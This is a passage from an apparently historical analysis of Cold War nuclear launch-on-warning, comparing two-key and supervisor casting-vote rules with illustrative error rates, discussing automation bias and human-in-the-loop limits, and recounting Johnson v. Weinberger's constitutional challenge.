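| Restricted casting vote | 0.000975 | 0.0592 |

The strict rule makes false launches 20 times rarer than with the computer alone, but it misses more than a fifth of real attacks. The casting vote reduces the misses to under 5%, but it makes false launches about seven times as common as under the strict rule, because it allows a launch after someone has objected. The supervisor would be an extra safeguard against false launches if he or she held a third key instead, so that all three had to agree. The false-launch rate would then fall to 0.000025, but 37% of real attacks would be missed.

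Under the full casting vote, 72% of false launches happen when the operator and the supervisor both wrongly report an attack while the computer correctly reports none. The chance of this is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.002475. The restricted version prevents these launches. It also prevents a response to real attacks that the computer misses and both people recognize, but these are only about 1.3% of all real attacks. On these figures, the added ability to respond does not justify letting two people overrule a computer that reports no attack. The case for it would be stronger if the computer missed attacks much more often than the people did.

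Marsh's trade-off between the two kinds of error holds if the evidence stays the same and only the threshold for acting on it changes. Independent judges bring new evidence, so they can reduce both kinds. The casting vote produces fewer errors of both kinds than the operator alone. Compared with the computer alone, it produces fewer false launches but more missed ones.

These small probabilities add up because they apply every time someone has to judge a possible attack. Hart and Goldwater's figures for 1979 and early 1980 include about 98 conferences a year on possible threats. If each conference counts as one such judgment, the computer would wrongly report an attack about once a year, which is close to Marsh's estimate of how often serious false alarms occurred. The strict rule would then lead to a false launch about once in 20 years, the restricted casting vote about once in 10 and the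 full casting vote about once in three. No government could accept any of these rates, so the real error rates would have to be far lower than the invented ones.

### When the supervisor is worth having

Compared with the strict rule, the restricted casting vote prevents a missed launch in 15.7% of real attacks and adds a false launch on 0.0475% of occasions when there is no attack. If both errors were equally bad, the restricted casting vote would be the better rule whenever the odds of a real attack were above about 1 to 330.

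A false launch is probably worse than a missed one, because it starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. A missed launch loses missiles in a war that has already begun, and the submarines can still retaliate. If a false launch is 100 times as bad, the odds that the attack is real have to be above about 3 to 10, or a 23% chance.

The earlier calculation of what a threat assessment conference meant put that chance at about 0.1% in calm times and 52% in a severe crisis. On those invented figures, the strict rule is better in calm times even if the two errors are equally bad, and the restricted casting vote is better in a severe crisis even if a false launch is 100 times worse. Borning's objection to switching on launch on warning in a crisis also applies to giving the supervisor his vote only in a crisis, as a designer might want to do on these figures, because that would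 loosen the rule when a mistake was most likely to be believed.

The full casting vote is much harder to justify. If a false launch is 100 times as bad as a missed one, the odds of a real attack must reach about 19 to 1 before the full casting vote is better than the restricted version.

### Where the error rates would come from

Nobody could have measured these rates in the 1980s. The best evidence about the officers is their record at the four threat assessment conferences Hart and Goldwater counted, where they correctly dismissed every false warning. That is reassuring, but officers who were wrong half the time would still have had a one in 16 chance of being right all four times.

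There is no evidence on how often people would miss a real attack. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, an analysis of the American launch process, reports no known case in which a fault suppressed a valid warning. Such a fault would be hard to notice because it would have no visible effect until an attack came, whereas a false alarm becomes obvious when no missiles arrive. The same analysis discusses Bruce Blair's report of a faulty circuit board at a launch site. The board would have blocked a launch order, but none came.

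Hellman, who applied engineering risk assessment to nuclear deterrence, explained why people are harder to model this way than equipment. A cooling pump in a power plant either works or has failed, but crises vary in severity, and it is often hard to tell which of two crises was riskier. He still thought crude estimates were useful, even if they were accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100.

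Crude estimates may be enough to compare the rules. If errors are independent, the strict rule has fewer false launches and more missed ones than either kind of casting vote, whatever the rates are. But a factor of 10 is the difference between one false launch in 20 years and one in 200, so crude estimates cannot show that any of the rules is safe.

### When the judges make the same mistake

Where the formulas multiply two error rates, they assume that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The statistician Cook distrusts very small probabilities for this reason. He reads a one in a trillion chance of system failure as one in a million, "optimistically". His example is Sally Clark, a British mother whose two children had died suddenly. The courts squared the probability of one such death to get the probability of two, but children in the same family share genes and a home,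 so the deaths are not independent.

An operator and a supervisor share a good deal too. They may look at the same display, they have probably had the same training, and both may know what the computer has reported. Suppose that when the computer raises a false alarm, the operator accepts it half the time instead of 5% of the time. The chance of a false launch under the strict rule is then

P = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005,

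which is 10 times the earlier figure. With a casting vote, the supervisor reviews the half that the operator rejects and accepts half of those, so a false computer alarm leads to a launch with probability

P = 0.01 × [0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5)] = 0.0075.

The full casting vote also allows false launches that begin with the operator. If those stay at 0.002475, the total is 0.009975, barely below the 0.01 for the computer alone, so the two human judges would add hardly any protection.

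The physicist Peter Zimmerman went further in *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers* (1988), written within weeks of an American warship, the Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In his early account, the ship's computers had classified the airliner as probably hostile, and the captain had acted on this. If a person always accepts what the computer reports, *h* and *s* are both 1 whenever the computer is wrong, and false launches are as common as they would be with no people involved. Experiments are needed to find out how far real operators defer to a computer.

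Judges can also share an error without deferring to anyone. Suppose that one in ten of the computer's false alarms comes from a fault that produces equally convincing evidence for everybody, as the exercise data of November 1979 did on the screens at several command posts. The operator judges the other nine independently. If *q* is the share of alarms with a common fault, false launches under the strict rule have probability

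P = c[q + (1 − q)h],

which comes to 0.00145 when *q* is 0.1. That is nearly three times the figure for independent judges, and the common fault accounts for more than two-thirds of it. Better training would not help much. Even an operator who never made a mistake of his own would leave the rate at 0.001, and a supervisor who looked at the same screen could not reduce it either.

According to *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, such a fault is unlikely to affect the satellites and radars together, but could arise in the equipment that carries their reports. In the two-key design, the operator's evidence must therefore reach him by a separate route from the computer's. The Strategic Air Command's phone call to NORAD in June 1980 met this condition, which made it closer to a second key than any further study of the officers' own display would have been.

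Adding a second computer would not necessarily help. Thompson pointed to the 1965 blackout, which began with several simultaneous generator problems and spread across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. All the grid-control computers worked as specified, but nobody had foreseen that combination of problems when writing the specification. Two launch computers built from the same specification would likewise make the same mistake in a situation it didn't cover, and if they had two of the votes, that mistake would decide the result.

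Even independent sources can mislead people together by coincidence. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* considers what would have happened if American sensors had detected a real Soviet launch at about the time of the false display in June 1980. An operator who checked the sensors directly would have seen a missile and might have taken it as confirmation of the 2,020 on the screen. If the 50 to 60 Soviet tests a year came at random, the chance of one during a given half hour would be about 1 in 320.

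### The minutes each judge needs

The error rates assume that every judge has time to examine the evidence. The computer needs about half a minute. The operator might need three minutes, which Blair says is how long NORAD's warning teams have for a first report. If the supervisor then needs another three to hear both sides and examine the evidence himself, a disputed warning takes six minutes to settle. The design could work against an ICBM attack, which Marsh estimated would leave a president 17 to 21 minutes. But if a submarine missile left the president three minutes at most, the supervisor would rarely have time to vote.

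Disputes would also be more common in a real attack. With the invented rates, the computer and the operator disagree on about 6% of occasions without an attack but in 21% of real attacks, mostly because the operator cannot believe what he sees. The supervisor would then learn of the dispute late, with warheads already on the way, from an operator who thought there was no attack.

More information might not speed up the decision. The computer scientist Borenstein, writing while Germany was still divided, described military systems meant to give commanders all the relevant data, which a general might use before deciding whether to launch his missiles. These systems typically held more than a person could digest in a lifetime and were "mind-bogglingly hard to use", although someone might need them to make a decision in minutes or seconds. A supervisor would be better off with a short list of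 what each sensor had detected and the operator's reasons for disagreeing with the computer.

The supervisor could also save time by starting when the operator does. All three judges would then examine the warning at the same time, and the decision would be final as soon as any two agreed. If both people take three minutes, settling a dispute would take three minutes instead of six. This would also help keep the supervisor's judgement independent, since he would reach it before hearing of any disagreement. However, he would have to judge all 98 or so possible threats a year. If the computer and the operator went first, he would be called about six times a year under the full casting vote and about once under the restricted one.

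Each additional key-holder adds delay and another person to reach. As the Soviet Union broke up, aides to Boris Yeltsin described a multiple-key system that required the central government and the leaders of four republics to all cooperate in a launch. Reason's *Defense* found this barely credible, because reaction time was so important to a country that had to launch its missiles or lose them. A majority vote suffers less from this problem than a rule of unanimity, such as the strict two-key rule, because it can proceed without one of its voters.

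### What silence should count as

If time runs out before the supervisor answers, the design needs a default action. Some writers assumed it would be a launch. Marsh described a model by the researchers Sennott and Crissey in which retaliation was automatic if officers took too long to resolve a false alarm. Their definition of launch on warning likewise counted anything officers could not show to be harmless as a threat that triggered a launch. Marsh objected that NORAD did not make decisions this way.

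The choice of default matters more than it may seem to. The next table gives the error rates for the restricted casting vote when the supervisor answers too late 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. It uses the original rates for independent judges and assumes that he is equally likely to be late whichever answer he gives.

| Supervisor answers too late | False launch, if silence means no launch | Missed launch, if silence means no launch | False launch, if silence means launch | Missed launch, if silence means launch |
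|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.000975 | 0.0592 | 0.000975 | 0.0592 |
| Half the time | 0.00074 | 0.138 | 0.0055 | 0.0396 |
| Always | 0.0005 | 0.216 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If silence means no launch, a supervisor who is always late leaves the strict two-key rule in force. If silence means launch, he leaves the computer in sole control. The operator's choice then makes no difference, because a refusal only refers the case to someone who will not answer in time. Under the full casting vote, the same default would let either the computer or the operator cause a launch alone, and the false-launch rate would be about 0.06, six times that of the computer by itself.

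The default also determines whether there is a person in the loop. If the default is not to launch, a person has to approve the launch. A default of launching leaves people only a veto, and the missiles can go before they have decided whether to use it. Schaefer thought a presidential veto over launch on warning "nearly useless", because the president would not have time for an informed decision. A lack of time would indeed take away the president's control if launch were the default. Under the opposite default, the president would keep control but the missiles might be lost.

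Other dangerous machines of the period also had defaults. Spencer (1986), in *US Navy reactors*, was replying to a second-hand report that the automatic systems on the Navy's nuclear reactors could only shut the reactor down without a person. He found this plausible because the submarine service did not trust automation in any crucial role and did not even use autopilots. Shutting down is a good default for a reactor because it is usually safe and the crew can restart the reactor later.

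Some systems have no safe default. In a letter reprinted in *RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985), Martin Moore treated the two possible errors of his rocket-destroying software at Cape Canaveral as "equally unthinkable", so doing nothing was as risky as acting.

The launch decision falls somewhere between the two. Doing nothing is not safe if the attack is real, but the country can still retaliate with its submarines and whatever else survives if the supervisor's yes comes too late for the ICBMs. Nobody can call the ICBMs back if his no comes after they have left. Silence should therefore count as no launch, unless the missiles can be disarmed in flight, as in one version of Garwin's plan. An essay published by the Canadian Pugwash Group argues for a stricter rule, "No Launch Before Detonation", under which even a prompt yes from all three judges would not be enough until a warhead had exploded.

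If a supervisor's silence counted as a vote for launch, a false alarm and a broken telephone line would together have the same effect as a false alarm and a supervisor who believed it. A military planner could reply that silence is evidence of an attack, because an attack might kill the supervisor or cut his line. Perimeter's reserve command posts relied on similar reasoning. But telephones also fail when there is no attack, and a supervisor may be silent because he is still checking.

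Under the strict rule, the operator's silence has the same effect as a refusal, since in both cases he has not turned his key. If the supervisor has a casting vote, the design has to distinguish the two, because the unturned key is useful evidence only if the operator has checked the sensors and found nothing. With a third answer, "not yet known", the operator could at least tell the supervisor that he was still checking, though the supervisor would still have to decide in whatever time was left.

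## Whether the operator and the supervisor can judge for themselves

An operator's key adds protection only if the operator might reach a different answer from the computer. Critics in the 1980s doubted that he could, arguing that he would have too little time, would see only what the computer showed him, and would tend to believe it. An officer who contradicted the computer also risked blame if it turned out to be right. If any of these objections holds completely, the operator's key adds no protection, and the supervisor's casting vote probably adds none either.

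### Too little time to judge

Borning expected the time problem to get worse as computers took over more of the work. As the data grew and the deadlines tightened, he wrote, "less and less time is available for humans to check the outputs". Schaefer thought launch on warning required one person to have the political expertise of a national leader and the automatic efficiency of an officer turning a launch key. She also reported that Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament institute, predicted the United States would never build a fully automatic system but would develop smoothly interlocking procedures for assessing a warning and responding to it. People might be involved at every step of such procedures without having much chance to stop the process.

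A default of no launch partly answers this objection, because an operator who runs out of time will miss a launch rather than approve a false one. The operator could still approve a false launch by saying yes too quickly. A planner who considers the risk of a missed launch too high has a reason to reverse the default.

The American Patriot air defence system shows the danger of reversing the default, so that the computer fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* recounts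 that the Army ordered the batteries off automatic mode after the Tornado was lost. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and the American pilot died. A safe default therefore also depends on the crew knowing which mode the system is in.

How much an operator can check in three minutes depends on what he has to find out. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's staff phoned NORAD and quickly learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Identifying an unfamiliar object, or working out why the Soviet Union would attack that night, could take much longer. An operator who only had to check whether the sensors themselves showed missiles could realistically do so in the time available, at least when the fault was in the computers and not in the sensors.

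More time would not guarantee a correct decision. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Borning noted that the airliner had first entered Soviet airspace more than two hours earlier. Soviet officers had far more time than launch on warning would allow, and they still ordered an attack on a civilian aircraft.

### Seeing only what the computer shows

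Peter Zimmerman claimed in 1988 that the man in the loop could be only as flawless as the computers. Part of his point was that a person who gets all the data for a decision from a machine is not really an independent check on that machine. Breaking Defense made the same argument 30 years later, drawing on the work of Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary.

All missile warning depends on computers to some extent. Nobody can see an ICBM crossing the Arctic, and even the satellites' raw data has to go through a computer before an officer can use it. But the operator can sometimes use different computers. Officers outside NORAD could do so for submarine missiles, but not for ICBMs tracked by the northern radars.

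The operator could get separate information by phoning the crew at a radar site, provided that the crew had its own display and the call got through. Communications were unreliable. According to Borning, only 38% of attempts to use the military's worldwide command computer system succeeded in a 1977 exercise called PRIME TARGET.

Giving the operator the sensor data, and not just the computer's conclusion, helps if the operator can interpret it differently from the computer. In a hypothetical example from Breaking Defense, an AI system mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. Given enough time, an operator could spot the mistake from the picture, but not from the label alone. A bright spot in an infrared image is harder to interpret, and if the computer mistakes reflected sunlight for a rocket motor, the operator may too. Petrov was better able to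 judge in 1983 because a separate group of operators was watching for missiles and had seen none.

Training could teach operators to recognise a faulty display, but realistic practice is risky. In 1987, a NATO workshop in Bavaria discussed software that would let officers practise on the live command system. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989) wrote that he attended as an adviser because he thought such software could start a war by accident. Exaggerating slightly, he wrote that whether anybody died when an officer pressed the launch button would depend on the word "SIMULATION" in a small line at the top of the screen. Programmers also usually build simulations less carefully than the real system, and faults could spread between the two. The workshop recommended avoiding such training in some settings. NORAD had moved its simulations to a separate centre after the false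 alert of November 1979.

### Believing the machine

Borenstein also worried that operators would do whatever the computer advised. He imagined an officer in battle who has seconds to decide, presses a "HELP" button, and gets a recommendation to press the red button. If people always followed such advice, he wrote, "the loop is closed almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

The officers Borenstein met were much less trusting than this. Laurie Wing, recently retired from the Royal Air Force, told him that most senior officers were deeply sceptical of their computers and reluctant to rely on them in crucial situations. Borenstein thought their scepticism showed common sense. To find out how many aircraft were at a base, an officer had to type something like "DD c=b 27 a16". The workshop wanted to make the systems easier to use, but that might also lead officers to trust them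 more.

Psychologists later studied this tendency under the name automation bias. People with automation bias accept an automated aid's output and ignore, or fail to look for, evidence against it. They can make errors of commission, by acting on incorrect output, or errors of omission, by missing a problem because the aid did not report it.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants monitored gauges while carrying out a tracking task, and an automated aid sometimes gave them incorrect instructions. Cummings reports that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission, although they could have checked the aid against other evidence, which contradicted it. She concludes that they almost always obeyed the aid, but the count does not measure how often each person made such errors. She also describes the evidence on whether training reduces automation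 bias as conflicting, and cites this experiment as one reason for doubt.

A decision aid can become harder to question because it is usually right. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended using it only for consultation. But if its advice is consistently accurate, overworked staff may begin to treat it as a rule and let the system make the decision.

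Every report of a missile attack on the United States during the Cold War was false, so an experienced operator had good reason to distrust such reports. He would also have seen the computer correctly report no attack on thousands of days. This experience would encourage him to believe the computer when it reported no attack and doubt it when it reported one. That might help prevent a launch on a false warning in peacetime, but it would make a failure to launch during a real attack more likely.

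How much people defer also seems to depend on what they know. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described. These results give some support for choosing operators who know the technology well, though the participants were members of the general public, not warning-centre staff.

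Neither experiment tested a launch decision under a real threat. The participants knew that a wrong answer would not kill anyone. The experiments cannot show whether fear is more likely to make an operator stick with the computer's answer or search harder for a reason to doubt it.

A simple way to reduce deference would be to hide the computer's verdict until the operator had given his own. He would have to judge every possible threat, because if he were called only when the computer reported an attack, the call would reveal the computer's verdict.

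This would also keep the operator in practice. Cummings cites research suggesting that people who mainly monitor automation lose skills and awareness of the situation. Breaking Defense gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot, a junior pilot suddenly had full manual control and pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A launch operator who had only watched the computer for years might also do badly when he had to disagree with it.

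### Iran Air 655: the crew misread the computer

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain ordered an attack, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

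The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. According to Cummings, the Navy's investigators found nothing wrong with the software or hardware. These findings contradicted Zimmerman's early account, which blamed the ship's computers.

The correct data was hard to use because the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work that out during a battle by comparing altitudes from different times. The Navy's report also suggested that stress had led people to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

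Automation bias does not explain this error well, because the crew's mistaken belief contradicted the computer's data. The error is closer to the case in which the operator and the supervisor both report an attack and the computer does not. With the invented rates used earlier, that case accounted for most false launches under the full casting vote. The restricted casting vote would block such a launch, which is a good reason to give the people and the computer a veto over each other.

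But Aegis only displayed the aircraft's altitude and code, and the crew had to interpret them. Giving a computer one of the keys would have helped only if engineers had programmed it to use that information and refuse permission to fire.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had decided that the same aircraft was no threat, but the captain of the Vincennes did not need his agreement to fire. In the launch design, the supervisor could provide this kind of second opinion, but only if the computer and the operator disagreed.

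### Who takes the blame

People may also agree with a computer because it gives them something else to blame. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues warned in 1983 that users "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and disclaim responsibility for errors. Cummings calls this psychological distance from one's decisions a "moral buffer". She cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, which suggested that even people who understood computers held them partly responsible for errors.

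A simple calculation shows how blame could change an operator's answer. Suppose that he thinks the chance of a real attack is *p*. He expects a personal penalty *a* if he wrongly agrees with the computer that there is an attack, and *b* if he wrongly contradicts it. If he cares only about these penalties, he will report an attack when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

p > a / (a + b).

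When the computer warns of an attack, a person must say whether he agrees. If both mistakes carry the same penalty, he reports an attack when he thinks one is more likely than not. If the penalty for wrongly contradicting the computer is nine times the penalty for wrongly agreeing with it, he reports one whenever he thinks its probability is above 10%. But if a false launch is 100 times as bad for the country as failing to launch during a real attack, and his answer alone decides, he should report an attack only when he is about 99% sure.

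This argument is weaker for a nuclear launch than for most other decisions, because there might be nobody left to punish an operator who dismissed a real attack. The officers who faced consequences had handled false alarms. Blair's account of crews fired for taking eight minutes to cancel an alert suggests that they had more to fear from being slow than from contradicting a computer. Petrov correctly rejected the alarm in 1983 but was later reprimanded for not keeping his logbook properly. Even an operator who expected no inquiry might agree with the computer for fear of failing his country.

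A default of no launch makes it easier for the operator to refuse, because he only has to leave his key alone. Under the strict two-key rule, that stops the launch. If a supervisor has the casting vote, the operator has to defend his refusal to the supervisor within minutes. The supervisor then faces a similar problem, because siding with the operator means contradicting the computer.

Holding people responsible can also improve their judgement. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in simulated flights that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that greater accountability led to fewer errors of commission and omission and better overall performance. What an officer has to answer for therefore probably matters. An officer who must explain which sensors he checked and what they showed has a reason to look at them,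 but he has little reason to do so if his commander punishes any departure from the computer's answer.

Adding a supervisor may make the operator less careful. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to feel less responsible for a task shared with others, and suggests using as few people as possible. She adds that researchers know less about what happens when a group shares a decision with a computer. The operator may trust the supervisor to catch his mistakes, but the supervisor would never see the most dangerous one. If the operator carelessly agrees with a false alarm, the two votes for attack settle the matter before it reaches the supervisor.

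A designer also cannot count on horror at the result to make people hesitate. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Only 35% refused to continue when the victim was out of sight, fewer than when they could see him. The victims of a missile launch would be thousands of miles away. The operator could also tell himself that he had only reported on a warning and that somebody else had ordered the launch. But Milgram's participants were obeying instructions, not judging evidence, so his results apply more to missile crews than to operators deciding whether an attack is real.

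### Why a perfect record proves so little

The best argument for the human check is that people have dismissed every false warning so far. The Union of Concerned Scientists article on the failed chip says we know the checks are "pretty good" because none of the many such incidents has led to nuclear war, but it adds that they are not foolproof. Hart and Goldwater expected more false alerts and thought the country would have to rely on the "collective judgment" of the people running the system to recognize them.

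Their confidence had some basis, because in 1979 and 1980 officers compared the displays with the sensors' data and correctly concluded that there was no attack. But this record cannot show whether people are good at telling real attacks from false ones, because there has never been a real attack. An officer who ignored every screen and always answered "false alarm" would have had the same perfect record.

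Even as evidence about false alarms, it is limited. The few threat assessment conferences are too small a sample to rule out even a high error rate. The 999 display conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983 look more impressive, since none of them led to a missile attack conference. Suppose that officers have the same chance *q* of mistaking each false alarm for an attack, and that the alarms are independent. The chance that they get *n* alarms in a row right is

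(1 − q)ⁿ.

For 999 alarms, this probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, or one mistake in 333. At 143 conferences a year, even that rate would mean a mistake roughly every two years. Many of the 999 were also easy cases, such as Soviet test missiles that were plainly heading somewhere harmless, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge a convincing false alarm.

Nearly all of these alarms came in relatively calm times, when an attack was very unlikely and disbelief was almost always correct. Schaefer quoted a warning from *The Nation* that in a severe crisis "jittery generals and a jittery President" might be less sceptical. Borning thought an isolated computer or operator error was probably a smaller danger than one that coincided with an international crisis and with alerts on each side that reinforced each other. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 did not test the officers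 under those conditions.

Human judgment was only part of the reason the false alarms of 1980 ended safely. The false display of 28 May disappeared from the Strategic Air Command's screen after six seconds, before anyone had to make a difficult decision. On 3 June, officers could dismiss the warning because they had separate data from the sensors. Their success is evidence for giving officers such data, and would not carry over to an operator who saw only the computer's conclusion.

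The record would also leave out any false alarm that had ended in nuclear war, because few people might have survived to study it. The known cases may be an incomplete sample, since governments kept much of the evidence secret. One of Blair's studies of command and control and launch on warning, written for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, was so highly classified that the National Security Archive (2019) could not find a copy.

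## Courts, legislatures and official promises that a person will decide

If an operator has neither the time nor the evidence to judge a warning, giving a person a key may be little more than a formality. In 1984, Clifford Johnson, a computer professional, made a similar objection to launch on warning and asked an American court to declare it unconstitutional. The courts dismissed his suit without deciding whether he was right. Governments have since promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises would still allow a computer to hold a key.

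### Johnson's complaint

Johnson was a Londoner who worked as a computer manager at Stanford University. The arrival of American cruise missiles in England prompted him to sue Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary. He filed the complaint without a lawyer on 29 February 1984. Neumann reprinted the main part of the complaint in his email digest the following year.

Johnson defined launch-on-warning capability as any procedures under which the United States could fire "non-recoverable" nuclear missiles in retaliation, if two things were true of the launch. It would respond to a warning that came from electronic equipment, and it would happen before anyone had firmly established that the presumed attacker had really started a war.

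This definition was broad enough to cover an option to launch that the president might never use. It also covered a launch that the president had personally approved, and one under any version of the two-key design, because the missiles would still leave before anyone had confirmed that a war had begun. The word "non-recoverable" excluded bombers. Garwin's 50 missiles are harder to classify, because nobody could have recalled them, but they would have landed without exploding unless the president armed them.

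Johnson claimed that launch on warning violated the constitutional provisions that give Congress the power to declare war and make the president commander in chief. He alleged that the response time was too short for "the intercession of competent judgment" by the president or anyone acting for him, which made the system "essentially autonomous" and created a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war through computer error. He argued that accepting this risk took the decision to go to war away from Congress and command of the armed forces away from the president. In a second count, he accused the government of violating the United Nations Charter, which requires countries to settle disputes without endangering peace.

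Both constitutional claims depended on Johnson's allegations about time. His case was strong for a submarine attack, in which Marsh estimated that the president would have at most three minutes, but weaker for an ICBM attack, for which she estimated 17 to 21 minutes. If an operator and a supervisor had time to check the sensors themselves, a launch would still fit Johnson's definition, but he could not easily have argued that a computer had made the decision.

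Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) advised Johnson and endorsed the suit. Computer scientists in California had founded the group in the early 1980s because they worried about military uses of computers, especially in nuclear war. Members in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote a paper on computer unreliability for a 1983 symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war. Peter Karp was defending CPSR's approach when he told John McCarthy that programmers had the experience to judge missile defence software.

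That experience could have helped Johnson show that a computer error might start a war, but it was much less useful for showing that the Constitution forbade the government to take that risk. The courts never tested the programmers' evidence, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a suit normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

### A question for the politicians

On 18 July 1984, the district court dismissed the complaint because it raised a "political question". American courts use this term for issues they think the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question. *Anticipating Lamm v. Weinberger II (Romer v. Carlucci)*, a 1988 law review article, explains that courts in military cases had mostly relied on two of them. One is that the text of the Constitution assigns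 the issue to another branch of government, and the other is that judges have no workable standard for deciding it.

British protesters met the same obstacle after they and several Americans sued in New York in November 1983 to stop the United States from basing 96 cruise missiles at Greenham Common in England. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1984), they argued that the missiles would make nuclear war or an accident likely, partly because the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons first. The court dismissed the case as a political question. To rule for the protesters, a judge would have had to predict how Soviet leaders would react to the missiles.

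Johnson's suit avoided some of this difficulty because he asked the court only to declare what the Constitution required, not to stop a deployment. According to the law review article, the Supreme Court had held that a court asked for such a declaration should first consider whether a "live dispute" existed between the parties. If one did, the court could issue the declaration even when no other remedy was appropriate. But Johnson still relied on a "substantial probability" of accidental war, which would have been hard for a judge to measure.

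### The hearing of July 1985

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, heard *Johnson vs. Weinberger* on 10 July 1985. The transcript shows that they were sceptical of both sides.

Claudia Brisson, who now represented Johnson, began with the false alerts. She told the judges that Hart and Goldwater had found thousands of them each year. She exaggerated, because the 3,703 conferences she cited were all routine. The four threat assessment conferences would have been better evidence.

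A judge asked whether Congress could fix the problem. Brisson answered that congressional approval would remove the objection about declaring war, but not the objection that the president had given up his own discretion to a computer. Congress could authorize the whole two-key arrangement in advance, but if Johnson was right about the president's command, it could not authorize a system that left the president no real choice.

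She also conceded that the complaint would no longer apply once the country was at war. Johnson's rule would therefore have lapsed during a conventional war with the Soviet Union, when officers would have been much more willing to believe a false warning of nuclear attack.

The judges had more trouble establishing whether launch on warning existed. Brisson said it did, then said it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". When a judge suggested that the government had not yet put it into practice, she agreed, then said the complaint might need to be amended to allege that it had. Johnson wanted a ruling based on what the public already knew, and did not intend to call military witnesses about their current orders. Members of the armed forces might later use the ruling if they were willing to testify in a suit to stop the practice.

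John Penrose, for the government, argued that a court should not consider launch on warning at all, because military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the president and Congress. He did not defend the policy itself, saying the issue was not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

One judge replied that the Constitution plainly gave only Congress the power to declare war. Penrose said that the president could commit forces to combat limited in time and scope. Asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be limited, he said it would be limited in time. The judge answered, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

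A judge then restated Johnson's theory more clearly than either lawyer had. If a computer would decide whether to strike and "no human being will be involved in that decision", then setting up the system was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred. By making that decision without Congress, the president would in effect have declared war in advance.

Penrose was not sure that this was Johnson's theory, and he had some reason for doubt. The judge had described a launch with no human involvement, but Johnson objected to any launch that left no time for competent judgement. A two-key design would easily answer the judge's version, because an operator or a supervisor would always have to approve the launch, but it would answer Johnson's objection only if they had time to assess the evidence.

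Penrose added that Congress had approved any launch-on-warning capability by paying for it. A judge objected that an appropriation did not amount to approval. The law review article gives a more exact test, which the same appeals court had used in an environmental case. Under that test, an appropriation counted as approval if Congress knew precisely what it was funding and specifically addressed it. The government could hardly have shown this in public while keeping its launch plans secret.

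A judge raised the strongest objection to Johnson's case with a hypothetical in which foreign bombers flew over American soil around 1940. Penrose agreed that the president could order fighters to shoot at them, or even attack the airfield they had come from, without first convening Congress. If a president may respond to an attack without a declaration of war, it is hard to see why he must wait for a missile to land.

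But the judge also saw that missiles were different, because they might arrive within minutes and the country might respond to an attack that was not happening, so that "we'll start the war rather than defend ourselves". In the bomber example, people had already identified the aircraft. A president who fires on a false warning believes he is defending the country, but nobody has attacked it. Johnson would have called this an undeclared war, and the government could have called it a mistaken act of self-defence. The Constitution's text does not settle which description is right.

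Penrose warned that Johnson's rule would leave the country exposed to a submarine missile fired at Washington, which he said could arrive in three minutes. He argued that Congress and the president had to be free to prepare a response that might deter such an attack. The judge who had raised the bomber example agreed that the ability to respond would be a powerful deterrent. Penrose's time ran out as he was about to argue that judges had no workable standard for deciding the case.

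### What the courts left undecided

The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy. Federal courts cannot give "advisory" opinions on policies that may not exist.

The evidence was secret. The war plan had contained an option to launch Minuteman missiles on warning since October 1979, which would have satisfied Johnson's definition. But Reagan's Directive 13 stated that the country did not rely on such a launch, which would have supported the court's finding that it was not official policy. Officials kept the policy ambiguous to deter the Soviet Union, which also made it much harder to challenge in an American court.

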